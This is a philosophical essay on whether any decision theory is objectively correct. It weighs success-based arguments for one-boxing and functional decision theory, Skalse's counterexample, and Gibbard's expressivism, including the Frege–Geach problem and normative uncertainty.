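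It also matters how many agents we imagine changing. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a prisoner called Twinky who has been arrested with her clone. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose both are disposed to confess. Twinky would have got ten years instead of five if she alone had been born disposed to stay silent, but only one year if both had been. As Garfinkel notes, the best-performing algorithm in such a case depends on which of these two changes we have in mind.

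*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which decision theory is best. Once we specify the comparison, the answer follows and there is nothing left to debate. One commenter objected that people before modern chemistry might have said the same about rival accounts of what materials are made of, and that decision theory may also need better concepts. Better concepts might well help us predict what agents will do or build useful ones. But the four figures in the table are already exact, and it is hard to see how a new concept could show that an agent ought to decide by the difference within a row instead of the difference between $990,000 and $11,000.

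### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists often put the comparison between actual choosers as a taunt: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causalists reply that one-boxers are rich because they had better options, not because they chose well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce, a defender of CDT, that illustrates this reply. A wealthy psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He warns you that on Friday he put a million dollars into your bank account if he predicted you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted you would accept. Whatever is in your account now, refusing leaves you $1,000 poorer than accepting. People who refuse are mostly millionaires, but they were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most of those who accept were choosing between nothing and $1,000.

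Causalists sometimes add that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Greene thinks this is false, because the predictor rewards those it expects to take one box, whether or not that is irrational. In Greene's view, causalists should instead admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

Evidentialists face the same taunt in a version of the problem with transparent boxes. The agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses, so her choice is no longer evidence about it, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. Someone whose theory recommends taking only the second box even here will usually find the million in it, and can ask the evidentialist why he isn't rich.

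### Success-first decision theory

Greene wants a theory whose followers do well in both versions, and proposes to test decision theories roughly as a pharmacist tests drugs, by varying the treatment, keeping other factors constant and measuring how patients do. A decision theorist can do this in thought experiments. She first imagines that the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited time and ability to think, so that differences in payoff don't come from ignorance or miscalculation. She then varies one thing and works out the average payoff.

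Which rule does best in Newcomb's problem depends on what we vary. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking one. If we vary the agent's decision theory, agents whose theory recommends taking one box earn about $1 million, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. Greene argues that, for someone who cares about causal effects, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to vary the act or the theory, and has little to do with how to define expected utility.

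Greene argues for varying the theory on the grounds that it would be odd for rationality to keep people from their goals, as false beliefs, bad luck and lack of ability can. The economist Thomas Schelling provides a precedent. In one of his games, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and picking at random wins half the time. Most people say "heads", so they win far more often than they would by picking at random. Schelling concluded that it is rational to follow whichever rule works best, however one might justify it.

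Success-first theories differ from EDT. In a case that Greene takes from Andy Egan, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that a single underlying condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but that smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Abstaining would be good news about her health, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, though some evidentialists dispute this. Neither her act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition, so on Greene's test she should smoke.

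Success-first theorists still have to decide when to start measuring a theory's effects. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out the plan that it would have been best to adopt earlier. But the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction has been made. In Edward McClennen's version, the agent sticks to resolutions she has actually made, which doesn't help someone who first hears about the game when the boxes are in front of her.

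Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have bound herself to given her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. If we judge this strategy by its causal effects, she needs a probability *q* that the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, binding herself to one box gains her $999,000 if the prediction hasn't been made and costs her $1,000 if it has. One-boxing is therefore better when *q* × $999,000 exceeds (1 − *q*) × $1,000, or when *q* is above 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent without evidence would have any definite value for *q*.

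Greene's own account has a similar problem. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can have influenced it. A test that still favours one-boxing then tests whatever produced her, and Greene says that this is not a study of her rationality. So the date of the prediction matters, even though one-boxers find the million just as often either way, and an evidentialist would find this as arbitrary as CDT.

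According to *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the volume that contains Greene's paper, most of the volume's contributors hold that rationality applies primarily to choices. Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the alternative that it applies to dispositions to choose. Greene's experiments cannot settle which view is right, because their result depends on whether they test acts or theories. The case for testing theories rests on the idea that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, which is itself a claim about what rationality ought to be like. A causalist who thinks the predictor just gives some people better options has no reason to accept that claim.

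### Does functional decision theory win?

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is the best-known recent theory whose defenders appeal to success. As Schwarz explains it, an agent following CDT considers what would happen if she chose each option, while an agent following FDT considers what would happen if FDT recommended each option. In Newcomb's problem, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, a good predictor would have foreseen this and left out the million. FDT therefore recommends taking only one box, even when the agent can see what both contain.

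Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every "fair" dilemma. In a fair dilemma, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that dilemma.

Schwarz replies that it depends how we measure success, and one of his examples is blackmail. Suppose that a blackmailer demands $10,000 to keep quiet about something that would otherwise cost the victim $100,000. The blackmailer is good at predicting who will pay, and approaches 99% of those who would and only 1% of those who wouldn't. CDT recommends paying, because by then the threat has been made and paying is cheaper. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. The losses are:

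| | Average loss over everyone | Loss for those the blackmailer approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay (CDT) | $9,900 | $10,000 |
| Would refuse (FDT) | $1,000 | $100,000 |

FDT does better than CDT if we count everyone, including people who never receive a threat, but worse if we compare only people who face the same decision. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose, but he admits he can't prove that this test is better.

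A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that a blackmailer who never makes mistakes would never blackmail anyone who would refuse, so the case in which FDT does worse is impossible. The commenter added that such cases are rare with a fallible blackmailer, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. The commenter's second argument is correct for the first column, but the two disagree about whether that is the right column to look at.

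FDT can also lose in the first column. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Followers of CDT in his position have no children and live much better lives.

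Limiting the comparison to "fair" problems doesn't resolve the disagreement. Schwarz says that if fairness requires the outcome to depend on behaviour in the evidential sense, EDT will often outperform FDT. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill calls it a weak argument to say that FDT does best in fair problems without being able to define them or explain why they are of special interest. He adds that saying FDT gets more expected utility in the classic cases begs the question, because the rival theories disagree about what expected utility is.

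Defenders of FDT do have a good reason to exclude some problems. For any theory, we can imagine a demon who kills its followers whatever the theory recommends. Greene also excludes such cases, and compares them to a drug trial in which somebody poisons all the patients who receive the drug. But FDT's defenders need a principle that excludes the demon and keeps Newcomb's problem, without assuming that FDT's way of evaluating options is right.

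### A problem on which any given theory loses

Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) shows how hard it is to find a principle under which one theory always does best. In its example, XDT stands for any decision theory. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes first worked out whether XDT permits taking the opaque box in this problem. If it does, the opaque box is empty. Otherwise, it contains $2,000. The agent knows all this.

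- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000. Anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing. Anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty. A theory that insists on the transparent box guarantees $1,000, and a follower of XDT can't get more than that and may get nothing.

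In each case, some other theory does better or offers a better guarantee. Amending XDT to handle this problem produces a new theory, and one can construct a problem for that theory in the same way.

This case differs from the one in which a demon kills a theory's followers. The payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and the boxes can be set up without knowing who will choose or what theory she follows, so the problem seems fair by the usual descriptions. Joyce's reply to "Why ain'cha rich?" doesn't apply either, because the boxes contain the same amounts for everyone. Nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour, since setting up the boxes only requires working out what XDT recommends.

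One of several responses Skalse considers is that followers of XDT and followers of its rival don't face the same problem. If they know which theory they follow, they have different expectations about what they will do and therefore about the boxes. But by this standard, a causal and an evidential decision theorist who know their own theories don't face the same Newcomb's problem either, so comparing their winnings, which made one-boxing look successful, proves nothing.

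Another response is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of a rival theory who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 is surely not making a mistake either. If both are right, what is rational depends on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

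The argument defeats the claim that some theory is never outperformed in a fair problem. Some theory could still do best on average over a particular collection of problems, perhaps the ones people are likely to meet. Anyone who defends this weaker claim has to say which problems count and how much weight each one gets. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every case, and concludes only that the rational act in a given case is the one that a theory that does best in that case recommends.

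### Money pumps and the expected value of what?

A more modest idea is that a good rule shouldn't lead to certain loss. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers. If she starts with an apple, a trader can swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, leaving her with the same fruit and three pennies less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and use it to argue that preferences shouldn't be circular.

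Even this argument has to assume something about what she values. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines buying a used sedan for $10,000 on Monday, swapping it plus $5 for a motorcycle on Tuesday, swapping that plus $5 for a sports car on Wednesday, and selling the sports car for $9,995 on Thursday. He ends up with no vehicle and $15 less, but he has enjoyed driving all three. He was exploited only if that enjoyment was worth less than $15 to him.

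In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a much stronger result about consistent preferences. Their axioms require that an agent can compare any two gambles, that her preferences don't form a cycle, that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference, and that mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which she prefers. If she satisfies these axioms, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

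The theorem doesn't say that the function measures how good the outcomes are. Garfinkel, replying to a comment by Wei Dai, gave an example that shows the difference. Suppose an agent has one point, and can give it up for a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion and one points. If she maximises expected points, she compares:

- Keeping the point: 1
- Gambling: (1/1,000,000,000) × 1,000,000,001 = 1.000000001

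She gambles. If she maximises the expected *square root* of her points, she compares:

- Keeping the point: √1 = 1
- Gambling: (1/1,000,000,000) × √1,000,000,001 ≈ 0.00003

She refuses. Both agents obey the axioms, because each maximises the expected value of a single function. As with the devil's offer, the option with the higher expected winnings is almost certain to lose.

Many economists define utility as whatever function the agent turns out to maximise. On that definition, both agents maximise expected utility, but neither can use the theorem to decide whether to gamble.

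The theorem also can't be used to choose between CDT and EDT. It starts from gambles whose probabilities are already given, and the two theories use different probabilities for the outcomes of taking one box. Each theory has its own representation theorem, which derives it from conditions on preference. Joyce proved one for CDT, and Ethan Bolker proved one that fits Jeffrey's version of EDT. Anyone using one of these theorems to argue against the other theory would have to show that the theorem's conditions are the ones a rational agent should satisfy.

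### Is winning enough?

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) generalise these doubts in *Winning isn't enough*. They argue that "winning", in each of its usual senses, either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or relies on assumptions that need a separate defence.

One sense of "does best" is avoiding strategies that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. The arguments for this show that an agent should act *as if* she had some set of probabilities and utilities. They don't show which probabilities she should have, or that she has to calculate with any. She might put the chance of rain between 20% and 60%, without settling on a number, and still avoid sure losses by ruling out bad plans and picking from the rest. In reply to a question, DiGiovanni conceded that an agent who keeps making new plans must also exclude those that looked dominated from her earlier point of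 view.

A second sense is doing well in the long run. Some methods come close to the best possible performance if one can repeatedly try different strategies and keep those that work. But some mistakes are permanent, and we never observe some of the outcomes that matter most to us, such as the total effect of an action on the distant future.

A third sense of "doing best" is having worked well in the past. Going with your gut may be a good way to judge people but a terrible way to pick stocks. To know where a method will keep working, we need beliefs about why it worked. If those beliefs were supported only by past success, we would also need a reason to expect that success to continue. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that at some point we have to rely on principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that we accept for reasons other than their results. They don't think this requires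 realism, and they compare it to reflecting on which ethical principles we find most compelling.

Some readers doubted that anyone holds the views the essay criticizes. One said he didn't know of anyone who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell us what to do, and the authors admitted that they should have cited more examples. The objection is fair against the part about dominated strategies, but it doesn't affect their point about choosing between decision theories, because people do argue that one-boxing is right simply because one-boxers get more money.

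Another reader defended this use of "winning" by arguing that what matters is which possibilities are real. On this view, if an agent's disposition to take one transparent box prevents her from ever facing an empty one, it is a mistake to count the empty box against her. This is a good reply when the predictor is perfect. But if the predictor sometimes errs, a few one-boxers do face an empty box, and saying that they should win doesn't settle whether to judge their choice by what it gets them there or by how people with their disposition do on average.

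### Choosing a rule for an agent one builds

Success seems a much better standard when someone is designing an agent. An engineer can specify the agent's goal and environment, then ask which program will achieve the most. Garfinkel thinks it makes no sense to talk about the performance of a normative claim, but has no objection to measuring the performance of an algorithm, as long as we specify the measure precisely.

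But the best program may break the rule that the engineer believes is correct. Garfinkel imagines asking a causal decision theorist what program to install in an AI system that will face many Newcomb problems and can't modify itself. She won't recommend one that always chooses as CDT says it should. If the predictor examines the finished system, installing a one-boxing program causes the million to be there, so CDT favours installing it by the same $979,000 that separates one-boxers from two-boxers. As with the pill that turns its taker into a one-boxer, she can recommend this and still believe that taking only one box is a mistake once the boxes are full.

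Sometimes the engineer needn't change the decision rule, because she can change what the agent wants. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others. Suppose Twinky cares as much about her clone's years in prison as her own, so she tries to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Staying silent is never worse and may be much better, so a Twinky who follows CDT stays silent. Similarly, a victim proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. This doesn't work for Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

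Deciding what to install is also a decision, and CDT and EDT can give different answers. Suppose the predictor studied the engineer yesterday, forecast which program she would write, and filled the boxes accordingly. She writes the program today. Under CDT, she should write one that takes both boxes, because nothing she writes can change what is in them. Under EDT, she should write one that takes a single box, because one-box programs nearly always win a million.

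## Can "correct" express a commitment instead of stating a fact?

One-boxers and two-boxers can agree about all the ordinary facts and still disagree about what to do. Expressivists conclude that no fact is in dispute. On their view, someone who calls CDT correct is expressing a commitment to choosing as CDT recommends. An evidentialist disagrees with her much as someone who wants to stay in disagrees with someone who wants to go out.

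### Accepting a norm

Allan Gibbard, who wrote one of the founding papers of CDT with William Harper, also developed the best-known expressivist account of rationality. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he proposed that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. This explains what it is to *judge* an act rational, but not what it is for the act to *be* rational. In *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (1993), Sinnott-Armstrong separates two claims: that such judgements express a special state of mind, and that they don't state facts. Someone could accept the first and deny the second, holding that whoever calls CDT correct endorses the rule and also ascribes a property to it. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks Gibbard's arguments don't count against this mixed view.

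Gibbard argues against factual definitions of "rational" by pointing out that people who understand the word can still disagree about what is rational. Suppose "rational" meant "doing what one most prefers". Cassius doesn't care about his future happiness, so by this definition he may rationally ignore it. Octavia thinks that reason requires him to give it some weight anyway. She may be wrong, but she isn't confused about English or logic, as she would have to be if the definition gave the word's meaning. Charlow (2018), in *Decision-theoretic relativity in deontic modality*, quotes this argument and notes that Gibbard also uses cases from decision theory, in which people who understand "rational" reject a standard axiom of rational choice.

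Newcomb-like cases work in the same way. In the interview *Allan Gibbard* (Adler and Weymark 2021), Gibbard uses a prisoner's dilemma played against one's twin, like Twinky's dilemma with her clone. He thinks one ought to confess, though confessing is evidence that the twin will confess too. But no empirical discovery would settle that one ought to. Moore inferred from arguments like this that there is a non-natural fact, which Gibbard finds obscure. Gibbard prefers to ask, as Ayer did, what state of mind a person is in when she thinks one ought to confess. Ayer answered that it is a feeling. Critics objected that people also ask what they *ought* to feel, and Gibbard wanted an account that covers that question too.

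Gibbard defined accepting a norm as whatever psychological state makes a person both avow the norm in open discussion and let it govern what she does. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that a person can conclude that she is required to report her betting income to the tax authorities and have no motivation to report it. Similarly, in decision theory, a causal decision theorist who took a pill to make herself a one-boxer still judges that taking both boxes is rational, but she takes only one. If accepting a norm requires being motivated by it, she is a counterexample. If it doesn't, Sinnott-Armstrong argues, the account loses what made it expressivist. Gibbard could say that accepting a norm only tends to motivate, and that the pill blocks the tendency, but he would then have to say how strong the tendency must be.

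### Plans for every contingency

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard replaced accepting norms with something like having a plan. To judge whether Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon, I suppose that I am in his situation and decide what to do. Economists would call this a contingent plan. Adler objected in the interview that Gibbard could not have been Caesar. Gibbard answered that a person's evidence could still support the belief that he was Caesar, just as people swapped as babies can have well-supported beliefs about who they are that could never have been true.

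Plans can cover situations that the planner will never face, so someone who expects never to meet a reliable predictor can still have a view about Newcomb's problem. Her view is a plan for what to do if she were the agent facing the problem, with that agent's beliefs and desires. This is also meant to explain why the two sides disagree. If each person planned only for their own situation, their plans would conflict no more than two diners' orders do. Ayars offers a different version of expressivism, in which the judgement that Mary should leave her marriage is a decision *for Mary*, rather than a plan for what to do if one were Mary.

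Gibbard models these judgements formally, using pairs of possible worlds, which settle every question of fact, and complete plans, or "hyperplans", which settle what to do in every situation. Landrum defines a hyperplan as a function that takes a centred world, meaning a world with a particular person and time marked, and returns a set of options. The content of a judgement is the set of world-plan pairs that it does not rule out. A purely factual belief rules out worlds, a purely normative one rules out plans, and many judgements rule out particular combinations.

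Suppose that there are only two worlds and two plans. In the first world the predictor has already filled or not filled the closed box, and nothing can change that. In the second, the agent's choice reaches back in time and determines what is in the box. One plan is to choose by effects, as in CDT, and the other is to choose by evidence, as in EDT. The pairs select these options:

| | Choose by effects | Choose by evidence |
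|---|---|---|
| Contents already fixed | Both boxes | One box |
| Choice reaches back | One box | One box |

Both sides reject the second world, so they rule out the bottom row. The two-boxer also rules out the right-hand column, and the one-boxer rules out the left. They agree about which world is actual, but no pair is acceptable to both. This captures how they can still disagree when they agree on all the facts, without adding a special normative fact.

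However, the table doesn't show that expressivism is true. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that one could treat beliefs about causes in the same way, as ruling out combinations of causal laws and other facts, and still be a thorough realist about causation. Similarly, a realist about rationality can replace the plans in the table with hypotheses about which normative facts obtain. Expressivists have to defend the claim that the columns differ in planning states rather than beliefs.

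### The Frege–Geach problem

An evidentialist can happily accept the sentence "If CDT is correct, then taking both boxes is rational." She doesn't commit herself to CDT by saying so. But if "CDT is correct" gets its meaning from the commitment it expresses, it seems to mean something different inside the conditional from what it means when a two-boxer asserts it. Then this argument would trade on an ambiguity:

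1. If CDT is correct, then taking both boxes is rational.
2. CDT is correct.
3. So taking both boxes is rational.

The argument is obviously valid, even if one rejects the second premise. Peter Geach raised the problem in the 1960s and credited the underlying point to Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem.

Gibbard answers that a sentence contributes the same meaning in both places, because its meaning is the set of pairs it leaves open. In the table, someone who accepts the first premise rules out only the bottom left cell, where the agent should choose by effects and should take one box. An evidentialist can accept this premise, since it leaves the whole right-hand column open. Someone who accepts the second premise rules out that column. This leaves only the top left cell, where the agent should take both boxes. Anyone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion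 has therefore ruled out every pair.

The weak point is the idea that one attitude rules out another. Two factual beliefs are inconsistent if they can't both be true, and we want our beliefs to be true. Silk observes that an expressivist can say "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are inconsistent because believing both is incoherent, and that everyone has to explain why it is incoherent. But for normative sentences the expressivist needs incoherence between attitudes of another kind, and many attitudes with opposed objects aren't incoherent. For example, a person can coherently want to go to a party and also want to stay at home.

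Plans are a better choice than desires, because a person can't carry out a plan to take both boxes and a plan to take only one. But plans seem to have too little structure to distinguish three ways of not thinking that taking both boxes is required. A person may have no view, she may think it isn't required because either choice is fine, or she may think she is required *not* to take both. "She plans to take both" can be negated in only two ways, as "she doesn't plan to take both" or "she plans not to take both", and neither means that she judges either choice to be fine. Gibbard therefore needs a further attitude of permitting an option, and he has to explain why permitting an option is incoherent with ruling it out. Critics such as Mark Schroeder object that he assumes the incoherence instead of explaining it.

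Gibbard has given two explanations of what is wrong with inconsistency. In 1990 he said that a person who contradicts herself risks dropping out of normative discussion, because others stop taking her seriously. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that her audience may not notice, and that people go on talking to bosses and friends whose views are inconsistent. In the 2015 interview that Adler and Weymark published, Gibbard said instead that incoherent plans defeat themselves, since some alternative plan is guaranteed to do better. That is plausible for plans that somebody will act on, but it is harder to see what harm incoherence does in a plan for what to do if one were Caesar, since nobody will ever act on it.

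### What "ought" leaves open

Charlow reaches a form of expressivism from linguistics. He argues that a theory of what "ought" means should not favour any view that a competent speaker could reject, including any decision theory. One of his examples is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and four bets pay the same prize:

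| Bet | Wins on |
|---|---|
| I | Red |
| II | Black |
| III | Red or yellow |
| IV | Black or yellow |

Most people prefer I to II, because they know the odds of red, and IV to III, because they know the odds of black or yellow. But III and IV are I and II with yellow added as a winning colour. According to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what happens in states where both give the same result, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. Savage considered the usual pattern irrational, but some theorists reject his principle. If one adviser says "You ought to choose III" and another says "You may choose IV", both know what their words mean.

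Charlow infers that the rules for using "ought" probably don't settle which decision theory is correct, even if something else does. Someone might object that the meaning of "ought" settles this without our knowing it, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. In reply, Charlow imagines two men in 1784, just after Henry Cavendish's experiments, confidently disagreeing about whether the liquid in a glass is water. Both are irresponsible, because neither yet knows what substance "water" refers to. The two advisers don't seem irresponsible in this way.

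He proposes to evaluate "ought" sentences relative to a decision problem and a decision theory. "You ought to take both boxes" holds relative to Newcomb's problem and CDT, but not relative to the same problem and EDT. In "If maximising causal expected utility is the thing to do, you ought to take both boxes", the if-clause shifts the decision theory to CDT for the rest of the sentence, so an evidentialist can accept the whole conditional.

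On Charlow's account, a speaker who says "You ought to take both boxes" expresses that her own way of deciding selects both boxes. He denies that the sentence means "CDT selects both boxes", because that reading would turn a disputed claim into a triviality, which was Parfit's objection to naturalist definitions. A hearer who decides differently can see that the two of them disagree, and they can try to agree on one way of deciding.

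### "Correct whatever I happen to think"

Two-boxers often say that CDT is *true*, that they might be mistaken about it, and that it would still be correct if everyone came to believe EDT. An expressivist seems unable to allow these claims. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" tries to show that an expressivist can legitimately make them, starting from attitudes alone.

If "it is true that CDT is correct" adds nothing to "CDT is correct", then anyone who can say the second can easily say the first. Plans also offer a natural way to read the claim that correctness doesn't depend on opinion. A complete plan covers situations in which the agent has become a convinced evidentialist, and a two-boxer plans to take both boxes even then. When she says "CDT would be correct even if I stopped believing it", she is expressing that part of her plan.

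This doesn't yet distinguish a requirement of rationality from a personal policy, since a teetotaller may plan never to drink, whatever he comes to think, without believing that drinkers are irrational. Gibbard answers that treating CDT as a requirement of rationality means accepting both CDT and a higher-order norm that requires everyone to accept CDT. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that a person might regard the higher-order norm as optional too, so she would need a third norm to require the second, and so on without end. A realist can avoid this regress by saying that an independent fact rules out all the alternatives.

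Expressivists have a harder time explaining error. Blackburn suggested that when I worry that one of my views is wrong, I worry that I would give it up if I improved my outlook by standards I now accept. Andy Egan objected that this makes some of my views immune to error. Suppose a two-boxer's view would survive every change that she counts as an improvement. Then, on Blackburn's account, she can't be mistaken about it. But she can still think that an evidentialist with an equally stable view is mistaken, so she must hold that stability rules out error in her view but not in his. Bob Beddor instead proposes that someone who says "I might be wrong about CDT" expresses uncertainty about CDT. This avoids Egan's asymmetry if expressivists can explain what that uncertainty is.

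If quasi-realism succeeds completely, it becomes difficult to say how it differs from realism. Charlow suggests that realists regard one decision theory as metaphysically privileged and anti-realists don't, though he complains that some expressivists will use the realist's words here too. Perhaps the two views differ in how they explain normative beliefs. An expressivist can explain why someone believes in CDT, and what that belief is, by citing the person's plans and history, without appealing to the fact that CDT is correct. But Enoch, a realist, holds that normative truths have no effects, so he must also leave them out of the history. The two sides then disagree only about what the belief consists in. Street has argued that a thoroughgoing quasi-realist also faces the realist's Darwinian problem, because anyone who asserts that there are attitude-independent answers has to explain why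 our evolved attitudes should match them.

Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, objects that Gibbard's account splits concepts in two. People use "reason for action" both to explain what someone did and to judge what she ought to do. They also use "rational" both ways, and an economist may say that a firm cut its prices because that was the rational thing to do. If people state a fact when they use the word to explain and express a norm when they use it to recommend, they seem to have two concepts where they think they have one. An expressivist could reply that the economist only means that the firm did what a certain rule selects, but then the claim doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the rule is right. Railton also doubts that Gibbard can draw the distinction he needs between fact and value, since that distinction is itself supposed to be a matter of fact.

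### Being unsure which rule is correct

Garfinkel's example of a person who is 60% confident in CDT and 40% confident in EDT is a problem for expressivists as well as for other anti-realists. Gibbard explains being undecided in terms of "hyperstates". A hyperstate, as Morton explains in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, includes a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. A person is undecided between the rules if some of the hyperstates she could reach by completing her present state of mind follow CDT and others follow EDT. This account leaves out her degrees of confidence. One could give 60% of the weight to the hyperstates that follow CDT, but weights over possible beliefs measure confidence, and it isn't obvious what weights over possible plans measure.

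Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that evaluative judgements vary in three ways: how certain a person is of the judgement, how important she thinks the matter is, and how robust her view is when new arguments come along. These can vary independently. I may be certain that a small favour is worth doing, or think it barely possible that some act would be a catastrophe. The expressivist needs three matching dimensions in desires and plans, but these vary only in strength and stability.

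Andrew Sepielli tried to supply the third by borrowing an attitude from Schroeder called "being for". On Schroeder's model, to think that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people who steal. Sepielli lets the degree of *being for* represent certainty and the degree of *blame* represent importance. Robustness is the stability of the degree of being for. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, who had pressed Smith's problem against earlier expressivists, object that certainty has a maximum, but it is unclear what it would be to be for something as much as possible. They also argue that Sepielli's way of scaling the degrees to behave like probabilities has unacceptable consequences. Julia Staffel thinks it is harder for expressivists to show why those degrees should obey the rules of probability than to find an attitude with suitable degrees. The usual arguments for the rules concern beliefs that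 can be accurate or inaccurate, or bets that events can settle.

### The evidentialist's wager

Decision theorists use such degrees in a way that makes the problem pressing. Suppose that an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT, and that she weights what each theory says is at stake by her confidence in it. CDT favours both boxes by $1,000 and EDT favours one box by $979,000, so she compares:

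- In favour of both boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 = $900
- In favour of one box: 0.1 × $979,000 = $97,900

She takes one box, although she thinks CDT is probably correct. She would do the same with any confidence in EDT above about 0.1%.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, William MacAskill and colleagues extend this reasoning to altruists. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason as I do, and my choice is evidence about theirs. EDT counts the good that all of them would do, while CDT counts only the good I cause, so more is usually at stake according to EDT. An altruist with even modest confidence in EDT should then mostly follow it.

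The result depends on measuring both theories' stakes in the same units. If each theory's preference counted equally regardless of how many dollars were involved, the agent above would take both boxes by 0.9 to 0.1. A single strength of attitude can't represent her state of mind, because the calculation needs her confidence and the stakes as separate numbers. Sepielli's account provides two numbers, but an expressivist still has to explain what makes a dollar under one plan comparable to a dollar under the other. The expressivist might say that a further plan about how much to let each consideration count settles this, but then the wager only moves people who already have such a plan.

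*The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) shows that a rule for handling this uncertainty is not neutral. Russell's agent, Rita, can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a coin toss for a mug worth 96. The gamble's ordinary expected value is 48. A risk-averse theory that squares the probability of winning values it at ¼ × 96 = 24. Rita is equally confident in each theory, so the gamble averages 36 and she should take it.

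Now suppose Rita can first ask an oracle which theory is correct and then act on the answer. Expected value gives consulting the oracle 40 and the risk-averse theory gives it 22. The average is 31, the lowest of the three options, even though asking seems sensible. Both theories value the oracle less because it might tell Rita to follow the other theory. Russell therefore considers a rule that uses each theory's valuation only in the cases where that theory is correct. Consulting the oracle is then worth ½ × 48 + ½ × 32 = 40, which makes it the best option. But both theories rank the gamble above consulting the oracle, so if Rita ought to consult the oracle, both theories are wrong.

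An expressivist also has to say what Rita would learn. Gibbard's remarks about ideal advisers suggest an answer. He imagines that full knowledge of what goes on inside people's bodies would put him off eating in company, and says he should ignore the preferences he would have in that condition. To regard a condition as ideal is to plan to trust the preferences one would form in it. Rita could treat the oracle as an adviser whose way of deciding she plans to adopt. Her uncertainty would then be partly about what the adviser will say, which is an ordinary fact. But this only helps if she has already decided whom to trust.

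### Using a rule without believing that it is correct

An error theorist thinks no decision rule is correct, but she can still use one. "CDT selects both boxes" is an ordinary truth about a function, and she can work out what the function selects and act accordingly because she wants to. If a colleague applies CDT and concludes that it selects one box, she can say he has made a mistake, just as she can say a chess move is illegal without thinking anyone ought to play chess. But she can't say that a colleague who uses EDT is mistaken to use it.

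Error theorists about morality disagree about what to do with moral vocabulary, and their proposals could also apply to "correct". Some would abolish the vocabulary. Richard Joyce (not the James Joyce who defends CDT) recommends treating morality as a useful fiction, and someone could likewise talk about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem the way we talk about what Sherlock Holmes would do. Olson would let people keep making moral judgements in everyday life and remember, when doing philosophy, that those judgements are false. An error theorist could also decide to use "correct" from now on to express her plans. She would then agree with Gibbard about how to use the word in future and disagree with him only about what it has meant until now.

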